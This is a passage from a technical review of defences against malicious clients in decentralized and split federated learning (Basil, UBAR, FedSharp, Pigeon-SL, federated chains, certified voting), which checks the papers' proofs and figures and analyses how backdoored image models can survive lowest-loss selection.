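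The ranking of the honest models has a problem too. By the appendix's own inequality, a step of size $\eta$ is sure not to raise the expected loss only if

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{\|\nabla L\|^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The text reverses the condition by requiring $\eta$ to be at least this large. The largest safe step is $0.1/M$ when the squared gradient is a ninth of $\sigma^2$, and it approaches zero near the best model. The proof therefore doesn't establish that, at the theorem's step size, the newest honest model is the best one.

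A weaker guarantee needs neither assumption. Suppose a client can compute the expected loss exactly. With $S = f + 1$, its pool always contains the newest honest model, so the model $z$ that it picks has a loss at least as low as that one's, whoever sent it. Adding up the progress made in each step, for any $\eta \le 1/M$, gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(z_s)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(L(w_0) - L(w^*))}{\eta T} + \eta M\sigma^2.$$

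Training therefore reaches a region where the gradient is small, even with a non-convex loss and a malicious majority. As with FedGreed, a malicious model can be selected only if it performs at least as well as the honest models on ordinary data, and a backdoored model may do so. The bound still requires IID data. In practice, clients estimate the loss from a small batch, so a slightly worse malicious model will sometimes be selected by chance.

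### UBAR, the method Basil competed with

Elkordy and colleagues compared Basil with UBAR, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues designed for gossip networks in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020). Guo and colleagues proved that in a gossip network without a defence, a single malicious client can change the model of any honest client, however distant, by scaling up what it sends enough to offset the averaging at each step on the way. To reach a client three steps away, with ten neighbours at each step, it multiplies what it sends by $11^3 = 1{,}331$.

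UBAR filters the neighbours' models twice, by distance and then by loss.

1. A client keeps the models closest to its own. The number it keeps is its estimate of how many neighbours are honest.
2. It tests these on a batch of its own data and averages the ones whose loss is no higher than its own model's. If there are none, it takes the one with the lowest loss.
3. It mixes the result with its own model and takes a training step.

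The distance filter takes little compute and reduces the number of models that need the loss test, which catches malicious models that are close to honest ones. With 30 honest clients and IID data, UBAR matched attack-free training in all the tests by Guo and colleagues, even when half of all clients were malicious. But each client has to know roughly what share of its neighbours is honest. Guo and colleagues suggest that a client that doesn't know this should assume it has only one honest neighbour.

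Later tests on non-IID data were less favourable. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested UBAR with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and gave each client MNIST images mostly of one digit. The worst honest client had an error rate of 14% without an attack and 14% to 15% under six of the seven attacks. Under the seventh, in which malicious clients corrupt the features of their training data, the error rate was 90%. When each client held only three digits, the worst honest client's error rate was 42% without an attack, compared with 10% for plain averaging.

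Their own method, BALANCE, drops the loss test. A client accepts any model that differs from its own by at most 30% of the length of its own model, and this limit tightens to 11% by the end of training. The error rate was at most 11% in the main MNIST test and 14% when each client had images of only three digits. Basil relies entirely on a loss test, which seems to be a liability when clients' data differ this much.

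### Basil on CIFAR-10

The main tests of Basil used 100 clients, 33 of them malicious, with IID CIFAR-10 images and a small network of about 118,000 parameters. The convergence theorem requires a pool size of 34, but these tests used 10, so they rely on the small-pool bound instead. The malicious clients sent random noise, flipped the signs of whole layers at random, or used the single-parameter attack described earlier, which Elkordy and colleagues call the hidden attack.

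Basil withstood all three attacks, and its final accuracy was up to about 16 percentage points higher than UBAR's. Under random noise, UBAR's accuracy peaked at about 41% after about 500 rounds, and Basil reached the same level in about 100. An undefended chain did badly under every attack.

Some of that lead comes from faster training rather than from filtering out malicious models. Basil also converged much faster than UBAR when no clients were malicious, because a model passed around a ring accumulates a training step from every client in each round, whereas an update in a gossip network reaches only the client's neighbours.

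Without malicious clients, the undefended chain did better than Basil. Elkordy and colleagues attribute this to the small test batches, which sometimes lead a client to pick an older model by mistake and lose the training steps that came after it. Larger pools offer more chances for this mistake, and convergence slowed as $S$ increased. Setting $S = f + 1$ to get the full guarantee therefore slows training as well as using more bandwidth.

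Rounds also take longer on a ring because clients train one after another. At 10 megabits per second, sending one model takes 0.38 seconds, and the paper's timing formulas give about 40 seconds per round for Basil and 4 seconds for UBAR. Even with a fifth as many rounds as UBAR, Basil would need about twice as long to reach 41%, though the paper describes the two times as almost the same. In return, each device works only on its turn, which suits battery-powered sensors.

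### When each client has only one class

Elkordy and colleagues then sorted the CIFAR-10 images by class and gave each client images from only one class. Basil learned slowly without an attack and failed completely when malicious clients sent noise or flipped signs. UBAR failed even without an attack. Each client's own model had a lower loss on that client's class than other clients' models did, so clients mostly kept their own models.

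The cause is again the missing-class problem. If a client has only pictures of cats, the model with the lowest loss on its data is one that labels everything a cat.

Their remedy is for clients to share a little data before training, using a procedure called Anonymous Cyclic Data Sharing.

1. The clients split into groups, each arranged in a ring. Every client picks a small random share of its examples, leaving out anything sensitive, and divides them into batches.
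2. The first client passes a batch to the second, which keeps a copy, adds a batch of its own, shuffles everything together and passes it on.
3. Each time the collection comes round again, a client takes out its old batch, copies the rest and adds its next batch.
4. When all the batches have gone round, one client from each group sends the group's collection to the other groups.

After the first lap, a shared example could have come from any other client in the group, if clients don't collude. Anonymity is weaker on the first lap because the second client knows who sent it the first batch. Batches of a single example limit this leak but require more laps.

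When each client shared 5% of its data, Basil withstood both attacks and reached about 50% accuracy in 500 rounds. UBAR's accuracy stayed well below Basil's with the same amount of sharing. For 100 clients with 500 images each, sharing the data took an estimated 11 seconds at 100 megabits per second and added about 4% to the communication required for training. The paper also describes performance as reasonable when clients shared 0.5% of their data.

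Each client shares only 5% of its data, or 25 images, but receives 2,475, almost five times as many as it started with. In effect, every client gets a reference dataset that covers all ten classes and is 25 times the size of the one FLTrust's server typically used. Phone users might agree to share holiday photographs of landmarks, the paper's example, but hospitals could rarely share patient records.

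Malicious clients could also mislabel the images they contribute to the shared data. If a third of the clients are malicious, they supply a third of those images. Elkordy and colleagues tested only noise and sign flips in this setting and describe the result as robustness to software and hardware faults, which is a narrower claim than robustness to malicious clients.

In a further test with CIFAR-100, each client held images from one of 20 broad categories, such as fish, and treated some of its five subcategories as sensitive. Sharing images from only two subcategories worked about as well as sharing from all five. This result is encouraging for clients with partly sensitive data, but the only attack tested was again random noise.

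### Several rings at once

A single ring becomes slow when there are many clients. Basil+ randomly divides them into groups that run Basil in parallel. The groups then combine their models in a larger ring. The last few clients in each group send their models to their counterparts in the next group. Each counterpart picks the received model with the lowest loss and averages it with its own, weighting the received model by the number of groups it already represents. The clients at the start of every group then receive the final averages and again choose the one with the lowest loss.

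When 20% of clients were malicious and sent noise, 16 groups of 25 clients reached an accuracy 20 points higher than one group of 25, but took about 1.5 times as long to train. The larger system also had 16 times as many clients contributing data.

Small groups don't remove the risk of a run of consecutive malicious clients. The test with 400 clients had 80 malicious ones and a pool size of 6. Applying the union bound to every starting position in every group gives a failure probability of at most 2.2%, about 40 times as high as in Basil's main test.

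### FedSharp and noisy links

Basil's rule of choosing exactly one model has a weakness that no attacker needs to exploit. Any random error in a transmitted model stays in the chain, and the next transmission adds another. Sinha and colleagues studied this for wireless links that add a little random noise to every parameter. Training gradually corrects old errors, but more slowly as the step size $\eta$ falls. If a client averages $q$ received models, they estimate that the variance of the accumulated noise settles near

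$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2q\,\eta\,h},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise on one link and $h$ measures how steeply the loss curves. Their tests used $\sigma = 0.01$, a design value of $h = 1$ and a step size that fell from about 0.03 to 0.002 over 500 rounds. With $q = 1$, as in Basil, the accumulated noise then grows to 0.16 per parameter, about 16 times the noise on a single link. With $q = 33$ it is 0.028.

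Noise also helps attackers who use the hidden attack. Apart from the one altered parameter, their model is the average of the honest ones, and averaging cancels most of the accumulated noise. The malicious model can therefore have a lower loss than any honest one, and Basil often picked it.

FedSharp, which Sinha and colleagues designed for these conditions, stores models from $S = 2f$ predecessors. On its turn, a client does the following.

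1. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the models in its pool and computes each model's difference $v$ from that median.
2. It compares the largest entry of $v$ with a typical entry, using the ratio $R = \sqrt{d}\,\max_k |v_k| \,/\, \|v\|$ for a model with $d$ parameters, and rejects any model whose ratio is above $2.5\sqrt{2\ln d}$.
3. It tests the remaining models on a batch of its own data and averages the $f$ with the lowest loss.
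4. It trains from the average for several steps. One added penalty makes the model less sensitive to noise, and another keeps it near the average.

The ratio in the second step is meant to detect the hidden attack. For the MNIST network, which has about 90,000 parameters, random noise spread over all of them gives a ratio of about 4.8, while a change concentrated on one parameter can give a ratio of up to 300. The threshold is 11.9, so honest models should almost never fail the test because of noise alone.

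The tests used a ring of 100 clients, 33 of them malicious, under random noise and the hidden attack, with IID and moderately non-IID data. With noisy links, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy on MNIST, while Basil reached 29.4% to 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp reached 32.8% to 48.8%, and Basil reached 10.0% to 30.5%. Malicious models made up about 2% of the averages under the hidden attack on MNIST.

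Most of this gap comes from the noisy links. Basil deteriorated even when it rejected every model from malicious clients sending random noise, and it did about as badly with no malicious clients. On MNIST without link noise, it came within 1.3 points of FedSharp or did better, except under the hidden attack, where FedSharp was ahead even with noisy links. Ordinary internet connections correct transmission errors, so most operators would see much less benefit than in the headline figures.

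The two methods also ran with unequal settings. FedSharp used a pool of 66 models and five training steps per turn, while Basil used a pool of 10 and one training step. FedSharp therefore sent more than six times as many models and did five times as much training per round. Sinha and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement remains when both methods have the same resources.

Basil with 5% data sharing scored 31.6% on non-IID CIFAR-10 under the hidden attack, close to FedSharp's 33.0%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a difference this small from a single run doesn't establish an improvement. But FedSharp doesn't require clients to share raw data.

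### How averaging brings back the need for an honest half

Basil needs one honest model in the pool because it uses only one. To average $q$ models and still be able to fill every place with an honest one, a client needs at least $q$ honest models, so the pool must satisfy

$$S \ge f + q.$$

With $q = 1$ this is Basil's $f + 1$, and with $q = f$ it is FedSharp's $2f$. A client can receive models from only $n - 1$ others, so FedSharp requires $2f \le n - 1$, which means most clients in the whole ring must be honest. With 100 clients, FedSharp can allow for at most 49 malicious ones, whereas Basil's counting argument still holds with 98.

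The median needs an honest majority within each pool as well. Suppose $f = 2$, so that FedSharp stores four models, and both malicious clients are among the predecessors. On one parameter, the honest models have the values 1.0 and 1.1, and the malicious models both have 10. The median is the average of the middle two values, 5.55. All four models then appear to have changed a lot on that parameter, so they all fail the ratio test. When that happens, FedSharp keeps every model and chooses by loss alone, and models carrying the hidden attack have low loss.

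Sinha and colleagues note that $S = 2f + 1$ would give a strict honest majority. With a fifth value of 0.9 from another honest client, the median in the example is 1.1, and only the malicious models fail. An even split is also rare when positions are random. With 33 malicious clients out of 100, a pool of 66 contains 22 malicious models on average. But malicious models can form a majority if an operator sets $f$ too low or an attacker can choose which clients to hijack. The median will then fall among the malicious models' values, and the honest models will be rejected.

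## Training separate groups of clients and keeping the best model

In Pigeon-SL, by Park and colleagues, several short chains of clients train in parallel and the server chooses between the finished models, whereas in Basil several models travel around one ring and every client chooses between them. Pigeon-SL is a method for split learning, in which each client sends the outputs of its first layers and the correct labels to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and returns the gradient the client needs to train its own layers.

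### One round of Pigeon-SL

Before training, the server collects a reference dataset and sends a copy to every client. Each round then has four steps.

1. The server randomly divides the $n$ clients into $f + 1$ groups of equal size, which all start from the same model.
2. Within each group, the clients train in turn, each continuing from the model its predecessor passed on. The server keeps a separate copy of its own layers for each group.
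3. The last client in each group runs the reference data through its layers and sends the outputs to the server, which runs the remaining layers and computes the loss.
4. The server keeps the model with the lowest loss and draws new groups. The winning group's last client passes its layers to the first client of every new group.

The guarantee is an application of the pigeonhole principle. Each malicious client belongs to only one group, so $f$ of them can spoil at most $f$ groups, and at least one of the $f + 1$ groups is entirely honest. This is true in every round, wherever the malicious clients land. If $w_h$ is the honest group's model and $L_S$ the loss on the reference data, then

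$$L_S(w_{t+1}) \le L_S(w_h).$$

FedGreed has the same kind of guarantee, which also doesn't require an honest majority. With one client per group, the argument works even if only one client is honest.

The winning group may still contain malicious clients. Park and colleagues argue that if a mixed group has the lowest loss, its honest clients must have dominated the training. But a low loss only shows that the model does well on the reference data. Malicious clients have a copy of those data, so they can train on the copy and lower their group's loss without improving the model on anything else. Sending fresh reference examples for each validation would make this harder.

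### A last client that swaps the model

The last client in a group can cheat by validating with well-trained layers, winning the round and then passing corrupted layers to the next groups.

To catch this, the first client of every new group runs the reference data through the layers it received and reports the outputs before training. There are $f + 1$ of these clients, so at least one is honest, and its outputs will differ from those the server received during validation. The server then discards the winning model, goes back a round and picks another group's model.

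However, the server can't tell from a mismatch who cheated. A malicious client at the start of a new group could report false outputs to get an honest group's model thrown away, and Park and colleagues don't explain how the server would detect this. A majority vote wouldn't identify the cheater, because up to $f$ of the $f + 1$ clients reporting may be malicious. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, at least one of the five reporting clients would be malicious in about 72% of rounds. If any mismatch were enough to discard a model, the attackers could keep rejecting honest models until one of their own was left. The server could resolve the dispute if clients signed the layers they handed over, but it would then have to see those layers, which split learning normally keeps from it.

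### Pigeon-SL+ and the costs of both

Pigeon-SL discards most of the training in each round. With 20 clients and $f = 4$, only the four clients in the winning group contribute to the next model. Pigeon-SL+ compensates by training the winning group another $f$ times, which brings the number of useful client turns back to 20.

This extra training comes after validation, and Park and colleagues neither describe a second validation nor include one in their cost formula. A malicious client could therefore behave honestly until its group wins, then attack during the extra passes. If all four malicious clients do this, the winning group is effectively chosen at random and contains at least one of them about 62% of the time. The server could guard against this by validating again at the end and reverting to the earlier model if the loss had risen.

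Let $s$ be the number of examples each client holds and $m_0$ the number of reference examples. According to the paper's formulas, the clients together process the following number of examples per round:

$$\text{Pigeon-SL: } ns + 2(f+1)m_0, \qquad \text{Pigeon-SL+: } \Big(2n - \frac{n}{f+1}\Big)s + 2(f+1)m_0.$$

An undefended chain processes $ns$ examples. The table gives the computation relative to that chain in the settings Park and colleagues tested, all with 3,000 reference examples.

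| Dataset and clients | $f$ | Pigeon-SL | Pigeon-SL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 12 clients with 5,000 images each | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 12 clients with 5,000 images each | 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, 12 clients with 5,000 images each | 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients with 2,500 images each | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients with 2,500 images each | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients with 2,500 images each | 9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

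Pigeon-SL requires less work per round than Pigeon-SL+, but it also achieves less. With 20 clients and $f = 4$, Pigeon-SL needs five rounds and 100 client turns to get 20 useful turns, while Pigeon-SL+ needs 36. The difference in time is much smaller if the groups train in parallel, because a Pigeon-SL round then takes only about a fifth as long as a full chain. In that case, Pigeon-SL+ mainly saves computation and data traffic.

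### Whether the convergence proof covers malicious updates

Pigeon-SL has a convergence guarantee, within limits. With a suitable step size, the average squared gradient falls at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, even for a non-convex loss. The proof uses the inequality above to compare the winning model with the all-honest group's model, then applies a standard analysis to the honest group's training. It places no restriction on what malicious clients send during training.

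Park and colleagues first define the loss in the theorem as the loss on all the clients' data, which is the one that matters, but a lemma in the proof redefines it as the loss on the reference data. The theorem therefore guarantees progress on the reference data. It also assumes that the server's loss measurements are truthful, so it depends on the hand-over check.

Another step in the proof omits the difference between the honest group's average gradient and the gradient of the loss being minimised. This difference averages out over random groups only if the honest clients' data match the reference data. That is a reasonable assumption for IID data, but for non-IID data the theorem leaves out an error that could persist however long training lasts.

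Park and colleagues omit the proof for Pigeon-SL+ because they consider it similar to the one for Pigeon-SL. The same argument can't cover the extra training passes, because the inequality compares models at validation and nothing checks what the winning group does afterwards.

### What the tests compared

The tests used three attacks.

- **Label flipping:** malicious clients shift every label by three, so that a 2 becomes a 5.
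- **Activation tampering:** they send the server a mixture of 10% real outputs and 90% random noise.
- **Gradient tampering:** they reverse the gradient they receive from the server before updating their own layers.

On MNIST with three malicious clients, the undefended chain's accuracy swung widely from round to round under label flipping and gradient tampering, while both versions of Pigeon-SL trained steadily. On CIFAR-10, both versions learned under the activation tampering that stopped the undefended chain from learning. Pigeon-SL+ was faster than Pigeon-SL and generally beat the undefended chain at every number of malicious clients tested, up to five of 12 on MNIST and nine of 20 on CIFAR-10, but it became slower and less accurate as that number grew.

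The number of malicious clients always equalled the assumed number, $f$, so the tests don't show what happens when the operator underestimates it. As in FedGreed's tests, the reference data were plentiful, with more labelled images on CIFAR-10 than any single client had, and there was no comparison with a model trained on the reference data alone.

The only other defence in the comparison was an adapted version of SplitFed, in which clients train in parallel and a server averages their layers. Park and colleagues gave it the same groups and validation, and it trained very slowly on CIFAR-10. They left out robust federated aggregation because of "incompatible attack models". That is a fair reason for two of the attacks, which act at the point where split learning divides the network. But label flipping works the same way when clients train whole models, so they could have compared Pigeon-SL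 with the median or Krum under that attack. Because they didn't, the results don't show whether Pigeon-SL is better than robust aggregation for the same clients.

None of the three attacks plants a backdoor. *ZORRO* (2025) describes a defence against backdoors in split learning. This defence also makes no assumption about the share of malicious clients. Clients run the backdoor detection themselves and prove that they ran it correctly using zero-knowledge proofs, which allow a computation to be verified without revealing its private inputs.

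### The price of the guarantee

Suppose that 33 of 100 clients are malicious. The guarantee requires 34 groups, so each has only two or three clients. In each round, the server keeps the work of one group and discards the rest. Pigeon-SL+ would train the selected group 34 times in a row, which could overfit the model to that group's data.

Larger groups waste less but are less likely to be entirely honest. If the server draws $g$ groups of $s$ clients each, the average number of all-honest groups is

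$$g \cdot \binom{n-f}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

The table applies this to 100 clients with 33 malicious, and adds the exact probability that a round has no all-honest group.

| Groups | Clients per group | All-honest groups, on average | Rounds with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 20 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 4 | 4.9 | 0.03% |
| 34 | 2 or 3 | 10.4 | 0 |

Ten groups of ten would not work here, because most rounds would have no honest candidate. With twenty groups of five, about 15 of 500 rounds would have none. With 25 groups of four, the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is about 15%, which many operators could accept in return for larger groups. The full guarantee requires smaller groups because it covers the worst possible draw. An average draw with 34 groups has ten honest candidates, and the server needs only one.

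A server could also include the previous round's model as a candidate. A round with no honest group would then waste time but could not raise the loss on the reference data.

### Mining pools that build rival models

Groups can also train by federated averaging instead of in a chain. In *Resilient Federated Chain*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026) adapt a scheme from blockchains. A blockchain is a record copied across many computers, in which later changes to entries are easy to detect. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next entry by solving a puzzle that has no other use. An earlier scheme, Proof of Federated Learning, replaced the puzzle with model training.

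1. Each miner takes the latest model from the blockchain and sends it to the clients in its own pool.
2. The clients train in parallel, and the miner combines their models into one candidate.
3. The miners' candidates compete on a public validation set. The winner goes onto the blockchain, and every pool starts the next round from it.

The earlier scheme averages the models within each pool and keeps the averaged model with the highest accuracy. Resilient Federated Chain lets the operator choose a different score, such as loss, and combine the models within each pool using a robust rule such as Krum. The blockchain replaces the central server and keeps a record of the models. The competition between pools, rather than the blockchain, filters out malicious updates, and an ordinary server could also run it.

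The table gives percent accuracy at the end of training. The winning model was chosen by loss. The malicious clients flipped labels and enlarged their updates to carry out model replacement.

| Dataset and attack | Averaging, no pools | Averaging in pools | Krum, no pools | Krum in pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 97 | 96 | 84 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, one pool attacked | 10 | 96 | 82 | 84 |
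| CIFAR-10, all pools attacked | 10 | 16 | 84 | 84 |
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 91 | 91 | 86 | 88 |
| Fashion-MNIST, all pools attacked | 32 | 79 | 84 | 88 |

With plain averaging, the pools worked very well when at least one was clean, but badly on CIFAR-10 when none was. Using Krum inside the pools fixed this but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 points when there was no attack. Krum without pools did almost as well, so most of the protection in the hardest case came from Krum.

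By the pigeonhole argument, three pools are guaranteed to include one without attackers only if at most two clients are malicious. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of this work, divided 200 clients into three pools, or 100 clients into two. Under plain averaging, one malicious client in each pool was enough to plant a backdoor, with success rates above 80% on average. Using Krum within the pools kept the backdoor's success rate low.

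The backdoor results in the 2026 paper are harder to interpret. When every pool contained an attacker and used plain averaging, accuracy on the backdoor task was 88% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With Krum, it was still 58% and 78%. García-Márquez and colleagues count this as a successful defence because the loss on the backdoor task was high. They take the high loss to mean the model gave the attacker's answer with little confidence, in which case a confidence threshold would block it.

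The numbers don't fit this explanation. With ten classes, the model's top answer has a probability of at least 10%, so a prediction that matches the attacker's label has a loss of at most 2.3. The average loss on EMNIST was 12. Almost all of it must come from the 22% of images whose predictions didn't match the attacker's label, and on those the model was nearly certain of a different answer. Perhaps only about a fifth of the test images carried the trigger, and the model classified those correctly. In that case the defence worked, which would agree with the 2025 results. But the paper doesn't describe such a mixture, so an operator shouldn't rely on these figures either way.

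Combining pools with a robust rule also makes the pigeonhole guarantee cheaper. Suppose the rule inside each of $g$ pools withstands $b$ malicious clients. To overwhelm every pool, an attacker needs $b + 1$ clients in each, so at least one pool stays within its limit whenever

$$f \le g(b + 1) - 1.$$

Pigeon-SL is the case $b = 0$. With 100 clients in ten pools of ten, a trimmed mean withstands four malicious clients per pool, so the limit is 49 malicious clients in total. Ten pools are therefore enough for 33 malicious clients, while Pigeon-SL needs 34 groups. A trimmed mean over all 100 clients has the same limit of 49, so these pools add only a check on the result. With twenty pools of five, the limit rises to 59, which no robust rule could reach without reference data. The guarantee is weaker than Pigeon-SL's, because the best pool may contain malicious clients whose influence the rule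 limits but doesn't remove.

### Keeping every model and taking a vote

When the server keeps a single model, the defense depends on choosing the right one. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) keep all the group models instead. For each new input, every model predicts a label, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

The guarantee is easiest to follow when the groups don't overlap, a version that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added in *FLCert*. Each client stays in one group throughout training, so $f$ malicious clients can control at most $f$ votes. Suppose that without an attack, the winning label would get $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$. Each corrupted group can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result therefore cannot change if

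$$v_1 - v_2 > 2f.$$

If 20 groups vote 17 to 3, six malicious clients can't change the answer, but seven could force a tie. Similarly, if $f$ clients are malicious and the operator sees a gap of more than $2f$ votes, the answer would have been the same had every client been honest.

This certificate holds for any attack, whereas the CRFL certificate assumes that attackers follow a particular procedure. It also holds for any input, including one with a trigger, and requires no reference data. But to withstand 33 malicious clients, the winner needs a lead of at least 67 votes. One hundred clients would therefore have to form at least 67 groups of one or two, about twice as many as Pigeon-SL needs, and with exactly 67 groups the vote would have to be unanimous.

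Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and that the certificate covers for a given number of malicious clients. The 2021 version used 500 random, overlapping groups of ten, drawn from 1,000 clients. A malicious client then belongs to about five groups, so it can change more votes than it could if the groups did not overlap. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61. Even if every possible group of ten voted, the certificate would fail at 67 malicious clients, because more than half of the groups would then contain at least one. With 500 non-overlapping groups of about two clients each, certified accuracy was 81% with 100 malicious clients.

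Clients do no extra work when the groups don't overlap, since each helps train only one model, but the server has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction. Each model also has little training data, because MNIST's 60,000 training images are spread over 1,000 clients and a group of two has only about 120. That is enough for a useful vote on digits, but a harder task would need larger groups, which would leave fewer models to vote.

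Pigeon-SL avoids this shortage by redrawing its groups every round, so one model can eventually learn from many clients. But if a group with a malicious client wins a round, every group in the next round starts from that group's model. In the voting scheme without overlaps, a malicious client can affect at most one model.

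## Whether choosing the lowest-loss model removes a backdoor

Basil, FedGreed and Pigeon-SL all choose between models by their loss on ordinary data, which an attacker who plants a backdoor tries to leave unchanged. A model that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right has almost the same loss on ordinary data as a model without the backdoor, so ranking by that loss can't reliably separate the two.

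### The odds when clean losses match

Suppose a candidate pool holds $S$ models, $m$ of them backdoored, and the measured losses contain no information about which ones these are. Each candidate is then equally likely to have the lowest loss, so

$$P(\text{a backdoored model wins}) = \frac{m}{S}.$$

In Basil's main test, 33 of 100 clients were malicious and each pool held ten models. If those clients had sent backdoored models with normal loss on clean data, each pool would have contained 3.3 of them on average, and honest clients would have picked one about a third of the time. A pool of $f + 1$ models would still contain at least one honest model, but the client couldn't tell which it was.

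On a ring these odds compound, because an honest client that picks a backdoored model trains from it and passes on the result. With random picks from a pool of ten, each pick is on average 5.5 positions back, so a model's ancestry over one lap of 100 clients contains about 18 picks. The chance that none of those picks was a malicious client's model is $0.67^{18}$, or 0.07%. After a single round, nearly every model would descend from a backdoored one and would carry the backdoor unless honest training removed it.

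Attackers can beat $m/S$ by training longer on clean data. An honest Basil client takes only one training step per turn, so a malicious client that takes ten may well send the lowest-loss model in the pool.

A clumsy backdoor, however, lowers accuracy somewhat. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector of crime in surveillance video, and the stealthier of their attacks lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Whether a test detects such a drop depends on how much data it uses. Suppose the test compares the accuracy of two models, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of inputs. On a batch of 80 images, the size Elkordy and colleagues used for Basil+, a model that is 1.7 points worse would still beat an honest one in about 32% of comparisons. On 3,000 reference examples, as in Pigeon-SL, it would do so in about 0.2%. A large reference set therefore helps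 only against backdoors that lower accuracy.

### The winner's full weight

A selection rule that keeps one model gives that model a weight of 1, instead of the $1/n$ that each of $n$ equal clients has in federated averaging.

Over many rounds, malicious clients have the same average influence, about $f/n$, whether the server averages updates or selects one model. Averaging includes a small malicious contribution in every round, while selection occasionally adopts a malicious client's entire model. This makes selection much more vulnerable to backdoors. A selected model doesn't need the scaling that model-replacement attacks rely on, so there is no oversized update for a clipping rule to limit.

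If Pigeon-SL has 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every group's loss looks alike, a malicious client is the last to train the winning model in 20% of rounds. The probability of this happening at least once in ten rounds is 89%. The hand-over check wouldn't detect it, because the client validates and passes on the same layers.

In the published setting, FedSharp averages the 33 lowest-loss models, so each has only 1/33 of the weight. But if backdoored models have the same loss on clean data as honest ones, about 11 of the 33 would come from malicious clients. Those clients could all send the same backdoored model, giving it a third of the weight. FedSharp's screen checks for a change concentrated on one parameter, so it would probably miss a backdoor spread over thousands of parameters.

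### Which attacks the selection papers tested

None of the main tests of Basil, FedSharp and Pigeon-SL included a backdoor. Basil and FedSharp were tested against random noise and the hidden attack, Basil also against sign flips, and Pigeon-SL against flipped labels and tampered activations or gradients. Most of these attacks raise the loss on ordinary data, which the methods measure. The exception is the hidden attack over noisy links, where Sinha and colleagues found that Basil often picked malicious models because their loss was lower.

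Park and colleagues consider the case where a malicious group's model is selected, and write that a lower loss "simply indicates better performance, regardless of intent". This is reasonable for sabotage, since a saboteur whose model performs well has failed, but it is wrong for backdoors, where performing well on the reference data is part of the attack.

García-Márquez and colleagues tested backdoors against competing pools of clients. In the experiment where the backdoor got past plain averaging, every pool contained an attacker. There was no clean model to choose, so the experiment doesn't show how often selection picks a clean model over a backdoored one.

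### Backdoor absorption

The best argument for selection is that a backdoor may not last even if the model containing it is selected. Honest clients keep training the model, and their updates can overwrite what the attacker added. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) call this effect backdoor absorption and built a defence on it in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*.

In their setting, a model's owner assigns training steps to $n$ outside trainers, who work one at a time, and $f$ of them are malicious.

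1. The owner draws a trainer at random, with a probability proportional to its trust weight. All trainers start with equal weights.
2. The trainer takes one training step and returns the model. A malicious trainer can replace the batch of data with a poisoned one.
3. The owner checks a random 10% of steps. A check catches a malicious step 90% of the time.
4. When a check catches a trainer, the owner rejects the update and cuts that trainer's weight by 20%.

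Seddik and colleagues model the state of the backdoor as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Let $p$ be the chance that the next trainer is malicious and $q = 1 - p$ the chance that it is honest. After $k$ malicious steps the backdoor becomes active, meaning that its attack success rate reaches 50%. It then stays active through $h$ honest steps in a row, and its success rate falls below 50% at the next one. Any malicious step before then restores it to full strength.

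The time needed to plant the backdoor depends on what an honest step does to a half-finished one. If it does no damage, the attackers only have to wait for $k$ turns, which takes on average

$$\frac{k}{p}$$

steps. If one honest step wipes out all their progress, they need $k$ turns in a row, and the average wait is

$$\frac{1 - p^k}{q\,p^k}.$$

With a malicious share of 0.33 and $k = 5$, the first formula gives $5/0.33 \approx 15$ steps. The second gives $0.9961/(0.67 \times 0.0039) \approx 380$ steps, since $0.33^5 \approx 0.0039$. Real training lies between the two. Both numbers are small compared with a training run of thousands of steps, so the attackers should succeed many times even in the case that favours the defender.

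What matters next is how long the backdoor stays. Clearing it takes $h + 1$ honest steps in a row, and the average wait for such a run is

$$\frac{1 - q^{h+1}}{p\,q^{h+1}}.$$

Seddik and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and used a 3×3-pixel trigger. They estimated that two malicious steps were enough to plant the backdoor and that it survived 27 honest steps. The table uses their formulas with $k = 2$ and $h = 27$, for the case where the owner makes no checks.

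| Malicious share of steps | Average steps to clear the backdoor | Share of time active, if progress is kept | Share of time active, if progress is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28 | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 33 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 181 | 95% | 64% |
| 33% | about 225,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Absorption alone therefore works as a defence only when malicious trainers are rare. The experimental result is consistent with this: when half of the trainers were malicious and there were no checks, attack success was 99.5%, about the same as in the baseline without a community of trainers.

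A selection rule is in the worse position of the two. A malicious client can train its model for as long as it likes before submitting it, so one win installs a finished backdoor and $k$ is 1. The two cases then coincide, and the backdoor is active for a share

$$1 - (1 - p)^{h+1}$$

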